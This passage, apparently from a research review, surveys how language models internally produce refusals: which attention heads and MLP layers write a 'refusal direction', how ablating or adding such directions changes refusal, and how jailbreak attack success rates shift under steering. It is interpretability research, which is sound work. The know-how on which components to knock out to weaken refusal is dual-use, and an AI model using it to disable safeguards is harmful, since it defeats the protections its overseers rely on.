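The direction in this study differs slightly from the usual one. The researchers used 213 sets of closely matched requests. Each set contained one request that calls for a refusal for lack of knowledge, one that calls for a refusal on safety grounds, and a harmless counterpart for each. Subtracting the counterparts and averaging gave a knowledge direction $\hat d^K$ and a safety direction $\hat d^S$, both of length 1. The shared direction lies halfway between them:

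$$\hat d_{\text{common}} = \frac{\hat d^K + \hat d^S}{\|\hat d^K + \hat d^S\|}.$$

In the layer where the two directions agree most, each has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the shared direction. Many of the heads that write the shared direction should therefore also write the safety direction, though the heads may rank differently for each.

The researchers scored each head by how much more it wrote along the chosen direction on refused requests than on the matched harmless ones. In Llama and Qwen, the top five heads were all in the last fifth of the network. In Gemma, they were spread between 12% and 60% of the way through. Most heads scored close to zero for both kinds of refusal. Heads with high scores for one kind tended to have high scores for the other, although a few wrote for only one. This is compatible with the long tail in OLMo-3, where most heads also write little but dozens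 write more.

Next, the researchers knocked out the top five heads and, for comparison, 20 random selections of heads. In all three models, knocking out the top five reduced the projection onto the shared direction more. In the reverse test, they patched the five heads' outputs into runs on harmless requests, which raised the projection more than patching random heads did.

This result is partly built into the method. The researchers chose the heads that wrote the most along the direction, so removing them was bound to lower the projection unless something else compensated. The test does show that such self-repair didn't cancel the effect. But both tests measured the projection, so they don't show whether the models refused more or less often.

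### Heads chosen by what they attend to

Researchers don't always use the refusal direction to find "refusal heads". Arditi and colleagues used it to choose eight heads in a small Qwen model for their experiment on adversarial suffixes, but Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, chose heads in Qwen3-4B by their attention patterns.

Qwen3-4B can write out its reasoning before it answers. If the user switches this off, the template leaves an empty space where the reasoning would go. Yan and colleagues looked for heads that attended strongly to this empty space as the model produced the first word of its answer to a harmful request. In one example, head 16 in layer 10 attended to the "assistant" token when reasoning was on and to the empty space when it was off. The most influential heads were mostly in lower layers.

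This criterion concerns only the QK circuit, so it doesn't show what the head writes. To test whether the heads mattered for refusal, Yan and colleagues removed them and measured the residual stream with a probe. The probe was the mean activation on harmful requests that the model refused minus the mean on harmful requests that it answered. Removing the selected heads lowered the probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did.

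In one respect this is stronger evidence than the comparison in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, because the researchers selected heads by one quantity and tested them on another. But it doesn't show whether the heads write the refusal direction themselves or write something else that causes later heads to write it. Their position in the lower layers fits either explanation.

### The attention output compared with the accumulated stream

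If attention layers write the refusal direction, it should be detectable in their outputs before those outputs are added to the residual stream. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares directions estimated at attention outputs with directions estimated in the stream. The difference in means in the stream after a given layer sums the contributions of every component up to that point, whereas a direction estimated at one attention layer's output contains only that layer's contribution.

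Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether adding these directions restored refusal to harmful requests placed inside a jailbreak text that made the models comply. They estimated directions at the attention outputs of eight layers between layers 10 and 24 and added all eight. Attack success fell from 98% to 14% in Mistral 7B and from 25% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B. A direction estimated in the residual stream tended to garble the model's text at the strengths they used.

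This comparison has an obvious flaw. In Mistral, the stream vector is about 28 times as long as the attention output at the layer they measured, so a push that is modest in one place may be large or negligible in the other. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran a control in which every push had the same absolute size. They ran it on Mistral and on Falcon-Mamba, a model that has no attention and passes information between tokens through a recurrent state. Its block output takes the place of the attention output. The figures are attack success rates on 100 requests:

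| Direction estimated in | Direction added to | Mistral 7B | Falcon-Mamba 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention or block output | Attention or block output | 15% | 6% |
| Attention or block output | Residual stream | 23% | 6% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 48% | 100% |

The first two rows differ only in where the researchers added the direction. For Mistral the confidence intervals overlap (9–23% and 16–32%), so the difference may be noise. For Falcon-Mamba the two rows had to match, because each block adds only its own output to the stream, so adding the direction to that output also adds it to the stream. The third row changes where the direction comes from, and the effect on refusal is much weaker. Much of Falcon-Mamba's text was broken, and the judge model counted broken text as compliance, so the 100% doesn't mean that the model gave useful harmful answers every time.

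This seems to conflict with the 13-model study, in which adding a direction from the stream made models refuse harmless requests. One difference is that Bosco and Srinivasan's pushes had to overcome a jailbreak, but the strength of the push also matters. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, Bosco and Srinivasan added the stream direction at 5% of the stream's own length. Attack success fell from 27.5% to 7.5%, and every answer was coherent. At 10%, only 72.5% of the answers were coherent, and at 15% none were. A direction from the stream can therefore control refusal, but only within a narrow range of strengths. This may be because the stream direction also contains every other difference between harmful and harmless requests that earlier layers have written, and a strong push amplifies all of them.

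The finding also isn't specific to attention, since the direction worked about as well in Llama and better in Mistral when Bosco and Srinivasan estimated it at MLP outputs. The improvement came from estimating the direction from one layer's new output instead of from the residual stream, which is the running total. The result is evidence that attention outputs across a wide range of middle layers are one place where the refusal direction is written. Because the researchers treated each attention layer as a whole and added all eight directions together, the result doesn't show which heads are responsible or whether any single layer would be enough.

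### What recurs across models

The studies that looked at individual heads place them at very different depths. In this table, 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end:

| Model | How the researchers chose the heads | Token | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Effect of patching on "Sorry" and "Sure" | Template token before the last | 0.16–0.31 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Write along the layer-16 direction | Handover to the answer | 0.34–0.50 |
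| Llama 3 8B, retrained | Write along the shared direction | Last token of the prompt | 0.80 or later |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, retrained | Write along the shared direction | Last token of the prompt | 0.80 or later |
| Gemma 2 9B, retrained | Write along the shared direction | Last token of the prompt | 0.12–0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | Attention to the empty reasoning space | Start of the answer | Mostly lower layers |

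The depth of these heads varies even within the Llama family, but the methods differ too, so the variation can't be attributed to the models alone. The Llama 2 heads write at a template token before the last one, early enough for later heads to move the signal to later tokens. The Llama 3 heads write at the last token, close to the output. A single model could contain both groups, with the late heads passing on what the early ones wrote, but this is a guess because none of these studies applied both methods to the same model. The contrast between Gemma and the other two retrained models is more reliable because the same method was used for all three.

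The late heads in Llama and Qwen also can't be the source of a refusal direction from the middle of the network, where Cheng and colleagues found their most effective vectors. At most, these heads add to a signal that is already there.

Every study found several heads rather than one, and in Llama 2 and OLMo-3, heads other than the strongest also contribute to refusal or write the same direction. In all four models where researchers compared the selected heads with random ones, the selected heads had more effect on the internal signal. There is much less evidence about behaviour. Llama 2 is the only model in which researchers removed heads known to write a refusal direction and then read the model's answers, and it still refused.

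## Do attention layers or MLP layers do most of the writing?

Two studies from October 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Siu and colleagues projected each layer's output onto the refusal direction in four models and found that attention layers make the largest single writes. Weng and colleagues measured how much each layer raises the scores of refusal words in 18 chat models and found that MLP layers raise them more in every model. Both studies included Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The two teams probably measured different kinds of writing at different depths. Both treated each attention layer and each MLP layer as a single component.

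### Attention makes the largest writes along the direction

Siu and colleagues took the refusal direction $r$ from the stream near the middle of each network: entering layer 13 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 in Phi-4-mini, layer 17 in Mistral Small 3.2 and layer 19 in Qwen 3 4B. They calculated each component's share of the difference between harmful and harmless requests along that direction. In all four models, attention layers have the largest shares, while the MLP shares are smaller and spread over many layers. In Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 3 4B, one early attention layer, 7 to 10 layers before the point of measurement, has a larger share than many later components. Its write apparently stays almost intact in the stream until that point.

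The largest individual writes may not add up to most of the total. Siu and colleagues calculated shares only for the components selected by their elimination experiment, which were 13 attention layers and 32 MLP layers across the four models. In each model, the selected components account for 50–63% of the direction, and the rest comes from components outside the set. In Phi-4-mini, where the set contains two attention layers and nine MLP layers, the many small MLP writes could add up to about as much as the two attention writes.

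In two other models, Reblitz-Richardson found that MLP layers do 38% (OLMo-3 7B) and 30% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the total writing to the refusal direction. Attention layers therefore do most of the writing in both models, but the MLP contribution is too large to ignore.

Attention and MLP layers also differ in how selectively they write to the refusal direction. Siu and colleagues compared each component's alignment with the direction on harmful and harmless requests. MLP outputs generally point towards refusal on both. Attention outputs tend to point towards refusal on harmful requests, but on harmless ones they are roughly perpendicular to the direction or point against it. The contrast is clearest at layer 13 in Phi-4-mini and at layers 11 and 18 in Qwen 3 4B. Attention layers thus seem to supply most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, while MLP layers add a steady signal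 towards refusal on both.

This background signal may explain an odd result in Qwen 3 4B. The MLP layers at 12 and 14 have negative shares, which Siu and colleagues interpret as writing against refusal. But when the researchers erased the refusal direction from the outputs of the selected components, leaving these two layers out made the erasure less effective, lowering attack success by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the layers only opposed refusal, leaving them out should have raised attack success. A layer can have a negative share and still push towards refusal on harmful requests. For example, if it writes 2.0 units towards refusal on harmful requests and 2.4 on harmless ones, its contribution to the difference is $2.0 - 2.4 = -0.4$.

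### MLP layers do most to raise refusal words

Weng and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on words. They began with a refusal evidence score for the residual stream $h$ at any depth:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(h)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(h)}, \qquad z(h) = W_U\,\phi(h).$$

Here $\phi$ is the model's final normalisation, $W_U$ is the unembedding and $z_t(h)$ is the resulting score of word $t$. The set $R$ contains eight refusal words, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and $C$ contains eight compliance words, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The evidence score is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal words' combined probability to that of the compliance words, if the model had to produce its next word from $h$. At a score of 0 the two groups are equally likely, and at 3 the refusal words are about 20 times as likely as the compliance words.

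The refusal writing score of a component is the change in this evidence when its output joins the stream. With $x^{(l)}$ for the stream entering layer $l$ and $\tilde x^{(l)}$ for the stream between attention and MLP,

$$\mathrm{RWS}^{A}_l = \mathrm{RES}(\tilde x^{(l)}) - \mathrm{RES}(x^{(l)}), \qquad \mathrm{RWS}^{M}_l = \mathrm{RES}(x^{(l+1)}) - \mathrm{RES}(\tilde x^{(l)}).$$

A component could make refusal words more likely on every request, so Weng and colleagues subtract its average writing score on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They call the result $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$.

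An invented layer shows how this works, with two words in each set to keep the sums short:

| Request | Point in the layer | "Sorry" | "cannot" | "Sure" | "Here" | Refusal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Before attention | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Harmful | After attention | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Harmful | After the MLP | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Harmless | Before attention | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
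| Harmless | After attention | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −2.7 |
| Harmless | After the MLP | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | −3.2 |

In the first row, the evidence is $\log(e^2 + e^1) - \log(e^3 + e^2) = 2.31 - 3.31 = -1.0$. Attention raises it by 0.5 on the harmful request and by 0.3 on the harmless one, so its $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ is 0.2. The MLP raises it by 4.0 on the harmful request and lowers it by 0.5 on the harmless one, so its $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ is $4.0 - (-0.5) = 4.5$.

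Summing $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ over all layers gives the net writing of attention, $S^A$, and of the MLP layers, $S^M$. When these two totals are added, the intermediate evidence scores cancel, leaving only the first and the last. The embedding at the last template token is the same for every request, so the first score is too. $S^A + S^M$ therefore equals the gap between harmful and harmless requests in the evidence at the model's actual output, even though the intermediate steps are hypothetical.

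In Llama 3.1 8B, $S^A$ is −0.05 and $S^M$ is 12.32, so MLP layers account for the entire gap. MLP net writing exceeded attention net writing in all 18 Qwen, Llama and Gemma instruct models tested, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. The requests came from a benchmark that pairs 100 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar sentence structure.

The net figure for attention layers is near zero because they largely cancel one another on this measure. For every 100 units they write towards refusal words, they write 120 against them, while MLP layers write 32 against them for every 100 towards.

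### How both results can hold

Siu and colleagues measured which components build a direction halfway through the network, while Weng and colleagues measured which components have changed the word scores by the end. Both can be right, because attention layers may build most of the signal and later MLP layers may turn it into words.

The depths of the writes fit this account. Siu and colleagues' calculation stops at layers 13 to 19 and leaves out roughly the second half of each network. In Weng and colleagues' instruct models, a median of 63.86% of the positive MLP writing comes from the last quarter of the network, which the first study did not cover.

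In Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking of attention and MLP layers reverses depending on the measure. Reblitz-Richardson attributes 30% of the write along the refusal direction to the MLP layers, while Weng and colleagues attribute the whole net change in word evidence to them. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison isn't exact.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* also provides some indirect support. It found that the directions for the two kinds of refusal agree most between 25% and 50% of the way through the network, while features specific to one kind emerge mainly in the upper layers. The paper interprets this as the model first committing to refusing and later specifying the grounds. This also separates an early signal from its later elaboration, but it doesn't show that attention layers produce the signal and MLP layers elaborate it.

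Other findings rule out a strict division of labour between attention and MLP layers. Bosco and Srinivasan could estimate a usable refusal direction from either MLP outputs or attention outputs. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies attention heads whose outputs align with the refusal direction during the model's response, so attention keeps writing to it after the prompt. But this alignment doesn't show how much more likely these heads make refusal words.

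To settle the question, researchers would need to apply both measures to the same model, requests, token and layers, which neither study did. If attention layers scored higher on projections and MLP layers scored higher on word evidence at the same depth, the choice of measure would explain the disagreement. If MLP layers also scored higher on projections in the second half of the network, depth would be the better explanation. Researchers would also need to show that the late MLP layers respond to the refusal direction itself rather than another trace of the harmful request.

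### Holding the MLP layers still

Weng and colleagues tested whether MLP layers pass on what attention writes. They first swapped the output of one layer at a time between matched harmful and harmless requests, in 31 configurations (counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two). Swapping an attention output generally moved the final refusal evidence in the expected direction, but the MLP in the same layer responded little. If MLP layers convert the attention signal into words, the conversion must mostly happen in later layers.

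A second experiment combined two changes. The researchers installed attention outputs from the paired request at a few selected layers and recorded the final refusal evidence, $S_P$. They then repeated the run while holding selected later MLP layers at their outputs from the unaltered run, which gave $S_{P+D}$. With $S_{\text{clean}}$ for the evidence in the unaltered run, the fraction of the attention effect that disappears is

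$$\frac{S_P - S_{P+D}}{S_P - S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If the attention change raised the evidence by 10 points, but by only 3 points with the MLP layers held fixed, the fraction of the increase that depended on the MLP layers would be 70%.

With reasoning off, 64% of the attention effect in Llama 3.1 8B passed through the selected MLP layers when the attention outputs came from harmful requests. In the reverse direction, changing the attention outputs had no clear effect on that model. The fractions for the two directions were 65% and 69% in Qwen 3 8B and 82% and 87% in Gemma 4 12B, but only 19% and 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B, where most of the attention effect reached the output without those MLP layers.

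Holding any later component at its original output might pull the network back towards its original state. As a control, the researchers held the attention outputs at the same later layers instead. They used 50 pairs of requests that had played no part in choosing the layers, with these results:

| Model | Effect removed by holding MLP outputs | Effect removed by holding attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
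| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative figure means that holding the outputs fixed strengthened the effect. MLP layers mattered more in all three models, which is the best causal evidence that they relay the attention signal. The control used a different, smaller set of layers than the main experiment, and Llama's figure was much lower, which shows that the result depends strongly on the choice of layers.

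A further control held fixed the same number of later MLP layers, chosen at random. This removed 49% of the effect in Llama, 30% in both directions in Qwen 3 8B, and 74% and 84% in Gemma 4 12B. Holding the selected layers removed more each time, but only slightly more in Gemma. It therefore seems possible to interrupt the signal at many MLP layers, and the experiment gives little reason to attribute the relay to a particular few.

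The attention change also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Out of 100, Qwen 3 8B refused 11 in the unaltered run, 39 after the attention change, and 14 when the MLP layers were also held fixed. Gemma 4 12B refused 14, 58 and 16. With reasoning on, however, the attention change hardly affected refusals in either model, so the MLP layers had almost no effect to pass on.

### How far to trust the word scores

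Refusal evidence is a form of logit lens and shares its main weakness. Information a model relies on later may not appear among the top-ranked words, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens is also systematically biased toward certain words until the very end of the network. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often the input word in more than half of the layers.

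A fixed preference has limited effect here, because subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one largely removes it. Signals that the unembedding doesn't pick up are a bigger problem. If an attention layer writes the harm signal in such a form and an MLP layer 20 layers later converts it, the writing score attributes the signal entirely to the MLP layer. The score therefore shows where refusal becomes readable as words, which may be many layers after it originates.

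The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that its predictions match the model's final output, would not solve this. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it too shows what the model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing, and it skips over intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does. It might show a refusal at an early layer when the model only computes that refusal in later layers.

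Path patching offers a better check on logit-lens results. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used it to measure individual MLP neurons' direct effects on the output, which differed from the logit-lens results only in magnitude. Weng and colleagues provide a partial check of the same kind for the claim that late MLP layers promote refusal words. They exchanged single MLP outputs between runs and measured the effect at the end of the network. Inserting MLP outputs from harmful requests into runs on harmless ones generally raised the final refusal evidence, particularly in later layers.

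MLP layers might make large changes to all word scores, not just those of refusal words, so Weng and colleagues built 16 control vocabularies of the same size as the refusal vocabulary. Eight contained random tokens, and eight contained tokens whose unembedding vectors were about as long as those of the refusal words. In instruct models, the positive writing of MLP layers was 4.20 times as large for the refusal vocabulary as for the median control, compared with 1.63 times for attention layers.

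The researchers also replaced the word list itself in three models. One alternative followed the 13-model study of the refusal direction and used "I" as the refusal word. The other two used the three or eight words that best separated each model's own refusals from its other answers, on prompts that appeared nowhere else in the tests. Each cell gives attention net writing first and MLP net writing second:

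| Word list | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | −0.05 / 12.32 | −1.94 / 16.73 | −1.46 / 18.28 |
| "I" | 3.84 / 11.10 | 0.47 / 15.39 | −2.19 / 19.57 |
| Three words from the model's answers | 0.47 / 14.65 | −0.52 / 15.40 | −0.83 / 19.50 |
| Eight words from the model's answers | 0.51 / 14.61 | 7.73 / 7.16 | 3.08 / 13.21 |

MLP layers lead in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception is Qwen 3 8B with the eight-word list, which adds words such as "request" and "illegal" to typical openings such as "I" and "cannot". Attention layers may promote the added words because they relate to the user's request, though the experiment didn't test individual words. The evidence that MLP layers lead is therefore stronger for words that open a refusal than for refusal vocabulary in general.

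### What post-training changes

Each of the 18 instruct models has a base model, which developers trained only to predict text. Post-training is the further training that turns it into a chat model. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models' attention and MLP outputs, and post-training didn't systematically improve their performance. What changed was the writing. MLP net writing rose in all 18 pairs, while attention net writing rose in 12. Weng and colleagues also found changes in how consistently, how selectively and how late the layers write:

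| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MLP writing against refusal, per unit in favour | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Attention writing against refusal, per unit in favour | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| MLP writing for refusal words relative to control words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention writing for refusal words relative to control words | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Median share of positive MLP writing in the final quarter | 23.01% | 63.86% |

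In the base models, the last quarter of the network does 23.01% of the writing, about what an even spread would give. After post-training, it does nearly two-thirds.

These comparisons are confounded because the instruct models received their chat templates and the base models did not. Weng and colleagues therefore gave both members of six pairs an identical plain-text prompt ending in "Assistant response:" and measured writing at its last token. MLP net writing was still higher after post-training in all six pairs, but the increase varied widely. It rose from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.66 to 1.06 in Qwen 3.5 9B.

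The shift towards late layers was much less robust. The final quarter's share rose in only two of the six pairs, and the median share, calculated from the published figures, went from 29% to 33%. The strong late concentration therefore seems to depend on the chat format as well as the training. This weakens but doesn't refute the argument that depth explains why the two October studies differ, because in all six instruct models the MLP layer with the largest writing score was still at least 58% of the way through the network, beyond the depths at which Siu and colleagues took their directions.

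Models already refuse some harmful requests before post-training. *SafeEvo* (2026) measured refusal rates of 15% to 48% in base models. But the direction that produces refusal after post-training may be mostly new. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson compared the final refusal direction with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.155, while 95% of random directions with matching statistics scored below 0.070. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so the base model was not gradually approaching the final refusal direction.

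### Writing at the start of the answer

Weng and colleagues measured when the writing occurs in six Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 models that reason before they answer. MLP net writing stayed weak at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to a median of 16.76 at the last token before the answer. Attention showed no comparable rise. Probes could detect harmfulness at every position, though less accurately in the middle of the reasoning than at its start or end.

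The jump doesn't require reasoning. With reasoning off, the medians at the start of the answer were 13.94 for MLP layers and −1.47 for attention layers. The jump also doesn't depend on the original word list. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, MLP layers wrote more at the start of the answer than at any of the three points within the reasoning on all four lists, by 10.00 to 26.47.

However, the measure itself produces part of this pattern. "Sorry" is a likely next word only where an answer can begin. In the middle of the reasoning, the next word has to continue a sentence, so the model would get a low score even if refusal was already determined. The result therefore shows when the model begins to put a refusal into words, which may be later than the point at which refusal is determined.

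Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a signal associated with refusal at stages where Weng and colleagues found little writing of refusal words. They trained a probe to predict refusal from last-layer activations and applied it to each token of the reasoning. The refusal score rose and then levelled off well before the answer. In poorly aligned models it fell sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning, while in better-aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking, it fell little or not at all. The probe may partly detect harmfulness, though, because it was trained on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary ones that were answered. Projecting each layer's output onto the refusal direction during the reasoning would show more directly whether the model is already writing that direction.

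Yin and colleagues traced the sharp fall to a small number of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, whose outputs lower the refusal score. Scaling down these outputs raised the score and made the models refuse more often. Attention can therefore help determine whether a model refuses even at the end of the reasoning, just before MLP writing peaks.

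## How does recognising a harmful request set off the writing?

A model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Probes detect harmfulness even in base models, which answer most harmful requests. Chat models also accept some harmful requests whose activations resemble those of other harmful requests. The components that write the refusal direction must therefore respond to something that exists before the refusal. Researchers have good evidence that harmfulness has its own signal, but much weaker evidence about which components respond to it first.

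### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* separated the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal by computing two average activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted, and checking which average was closer to requests that broke this pattern. Accepted harmful requests were closer to the refused harmful ones at the last token of the request, but closer to the accepted harmless ones at the last template token.

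This pattern has another possible explanation. The model may simply misjudge the exceptions, so that its activations at the template tokens represent an accepted harmful request as harmless. The researchers raised this objection themselves and addressed it with the reply inversion task, their name for the added question about whether a request could cause harm. A harmful request there calls for "Certainly", which normally opens a compliant answer, so a push towards harmfulness and a push towards refusal should produce opposite words. The slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also apply the test to a harmful request:

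| What the user wants | Unaltered answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The bomb example avoids the ambiguity of the cake example, where "No" could be either a refusal or the correct answer. Adding a direction that represented harm would have left the answer as "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed it to "No", which is wrong. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers agreed that the refusal direction works shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words, and may not amount to a decision to decline.

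Adding the harmfulness direction during harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 refuse them. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so adding 10 units along the harmfulness direction adds about 1 unit along the refusal direction. That overlap is probably too small to cause the refusals directly. More likely, later components read the harmfulness direction and write the refusal direction in response.

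Attempts to repeat the inversion result have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the strength of the push to that of a random direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied conversations that build up to a harmful request over several messages, and also found low cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction.

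The directions for harm and refusal can be nearly perpendicular and still belong to one causal chain, so a low cosine similarity between them doesn't show that refusal is independent of harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim of independence because harmless requests with alarming words, which the model often refused, had distorted the measurement. After the correction, refusal mainly followed harm.

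### Adding the harm signal in a multilingual model

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested this chain in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of the many alternative MLP blocks in a layer. The model is more likely to answer harmful requests in Indian languages than in English, but the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests is almost the same in both, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 at layer 11.

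Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages does not come from a failure to detect harm. However, the harm direction is 37.4 units long in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages, so the model represents the same distinction more weakly there. This may explain part of the gap.

They also computed a refusal direction, using activations from the point in the answer where the model reaches its verdict. Its cosine similarity with the harm direction was at most 0.10 at every layer. They then tested harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had previously answered, adding the harm direction at layer 10 as it responded. When they added it at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of these requests (95% interval 50–78%). The same change made it refuse 4% of harmless requests, and adding a random direction of equal length made it refuse about 13% of the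 harmful ones.

The effect depends on the layer where the direction is added. In a separate comparison, adding it restored refusal in 87% of cases at layer 5, 93% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Components in the middle of the network therefore seem to use the harm signal, which has much less effect when added after them.

Adding the direction in only one forward pass had no lasting effect. It raised the log-probability of refusal words by 1.70 at layer 10 and by 0.62 at layer 14, but lowered it by 1.31 at the output. Kompella and Mahajan infer that refusal builds up over the course of generation. The single-pass result only weakly supports this, because the log-probability at the output was −38.4 without the added direction. The model was very unlikely to start a refusal at that point, so the refusal words were a poor measure of whether the harm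 signal had triggered anything.

### A gate head and its amplifiers

Neither of these experiments identifies the components that connect harm to refusal. Frank proposes a specific chain of attention heads in Qwen 3 8B:

1. By layers 15 and 16, the activations separate sensitive prompts from matched control prompts.
2. Head 17 in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, attends to the sensitive words and writes a vector to the residual stream. On control prompts, it attends to punctuation instead.
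3. Later heads, especially in layers 22 and 23, strengthen the signal towards refusal. Frank calls these amplifiers. They attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, which suggests that they respond to what earlier components have written there.

The prompts used for this account concern Chinese politics, not harmful requests. One asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and its control asks the same about the Berlin Wall. Frank averaged the difference between sensitive and control prompts to get a sensitivity direction. Subtracting enough of it at the detection layer reduced refusals on the Tiananmen prompts from all eight to none. This supports the link between detection and refusal, but only for one topic.

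Output attribution gives the gate a low rank, 149th among Qwen's 1,152 heads on 24 prompt pairs and 292nd on 120 pairs. Frank therefore used a second screen, which weakened the part of a head's activation that writes along the sensitivity direction. The ten heads with the largest effects then underwent a final test that Frank calls activation interchange. It is a form of activation patching that swaps a head's activations between a sensitive prompt and its control.

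The outcome measure is the average surprise $\ell$, or negative log-probability per token, of the answer that the model gives to the control prompt. For a sensitive prompt $s$, its control $c$ and a head $h$,

$$G = \ell(s) - \ell(c), \qquad N_h = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad S_h = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c).$$

$G$ is how much more surprising the control answer is after the sensitive prompt. The arrow means the head receives its activations from the other run. Necessity, $N_h$, is how much the gap shrinks when the head receives its control activations during the sensitive run. Sufficiency, $S_h$, is how much surprise the head's sensitive activations add to the control run. Frank reports both as percentages of the average gap. If the gap were 2 units, a necessity of 1.13% would mean the swap shrinks it by about 0.023 units.

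Among the ten candidates, head 17 in layer 17 had the strongest combination of the two scores. Frank then knocked it out and checked whether selected later heads contributed less to refusal words. Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B went through the same procedure:

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened | Later heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
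| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The remaining head in Phi showed no clear change.

### How well the gate account holds up

The gate effects are small. Even in Gemma, where necessity is highest, more than 90% of the gap remains after the swap. In Qwen, the effect is unlikely to be chance, since randomly reassigning the signs in the data 10,000 times never produced as strong a combination of scores. The test also shows that the effect stands out among the ten candidates, but Frank did not run interchange on the other 1,142 heads, so a stronger gate may exist. The screen could have excluded a head that sets off refusal by writing along another direction.

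The interchange scores may also reflect something other than refusal. A question about Tiananmen Square makes an answer about the Berlin Wall surprising whether or not the model refuses, so a head that only carries the topic to later layers could score on both necessity and sufficiency. This is a particular concern in Qwen, which refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts according to the automated labels. Two human raters counted 22 and 44 refusals in a separate run, still a minority. Most of the gap in Qwen therefore probably comes from differences between the answers other than refusal.

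The knockouts are better evidence of a link to refusal, because they measure contributions to refusal words. In a check on 20 pairs, removing the Qwen gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, more than removing any of ten random heads from similar depths did. Head 7 in layer 22, the strongest amplifier, showed the clearest loss, with its contribution falling by 0.028 (95% interval 0.020–0.037).

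However, the evidence for this pattern is weaker than the head count suggests. For two of the five weakened heads in Qwen, the intervals barely exclude zero (−0.0047 to −0.0002 and −0.0076 to −0.0003), and they aren't corrected for testing six heads. In Phi, the head that grew stronger is head 13 in layer 16, which Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier. If this head mainly passed on the gate's signal, removing the gate should have weakened it. Self-repair could explain the increase, but the experiment doesn't test for it.

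MLP layers provide another route. They supply about 23% of the direct attribution to refusal words on Qwen's varied set of prompts, and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. Frank also ran interchange on the MLP layers, this time measuring contributions along the sensitivity direction. The top layers had necessity scores of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate. The gate still had an effect on prompts where the MLP share was high, so the two routes seem to operate together. The comparison is uneven because a layer has far more parameters than a single head, but it gives little reason to think that most of the signal passes through the gate.

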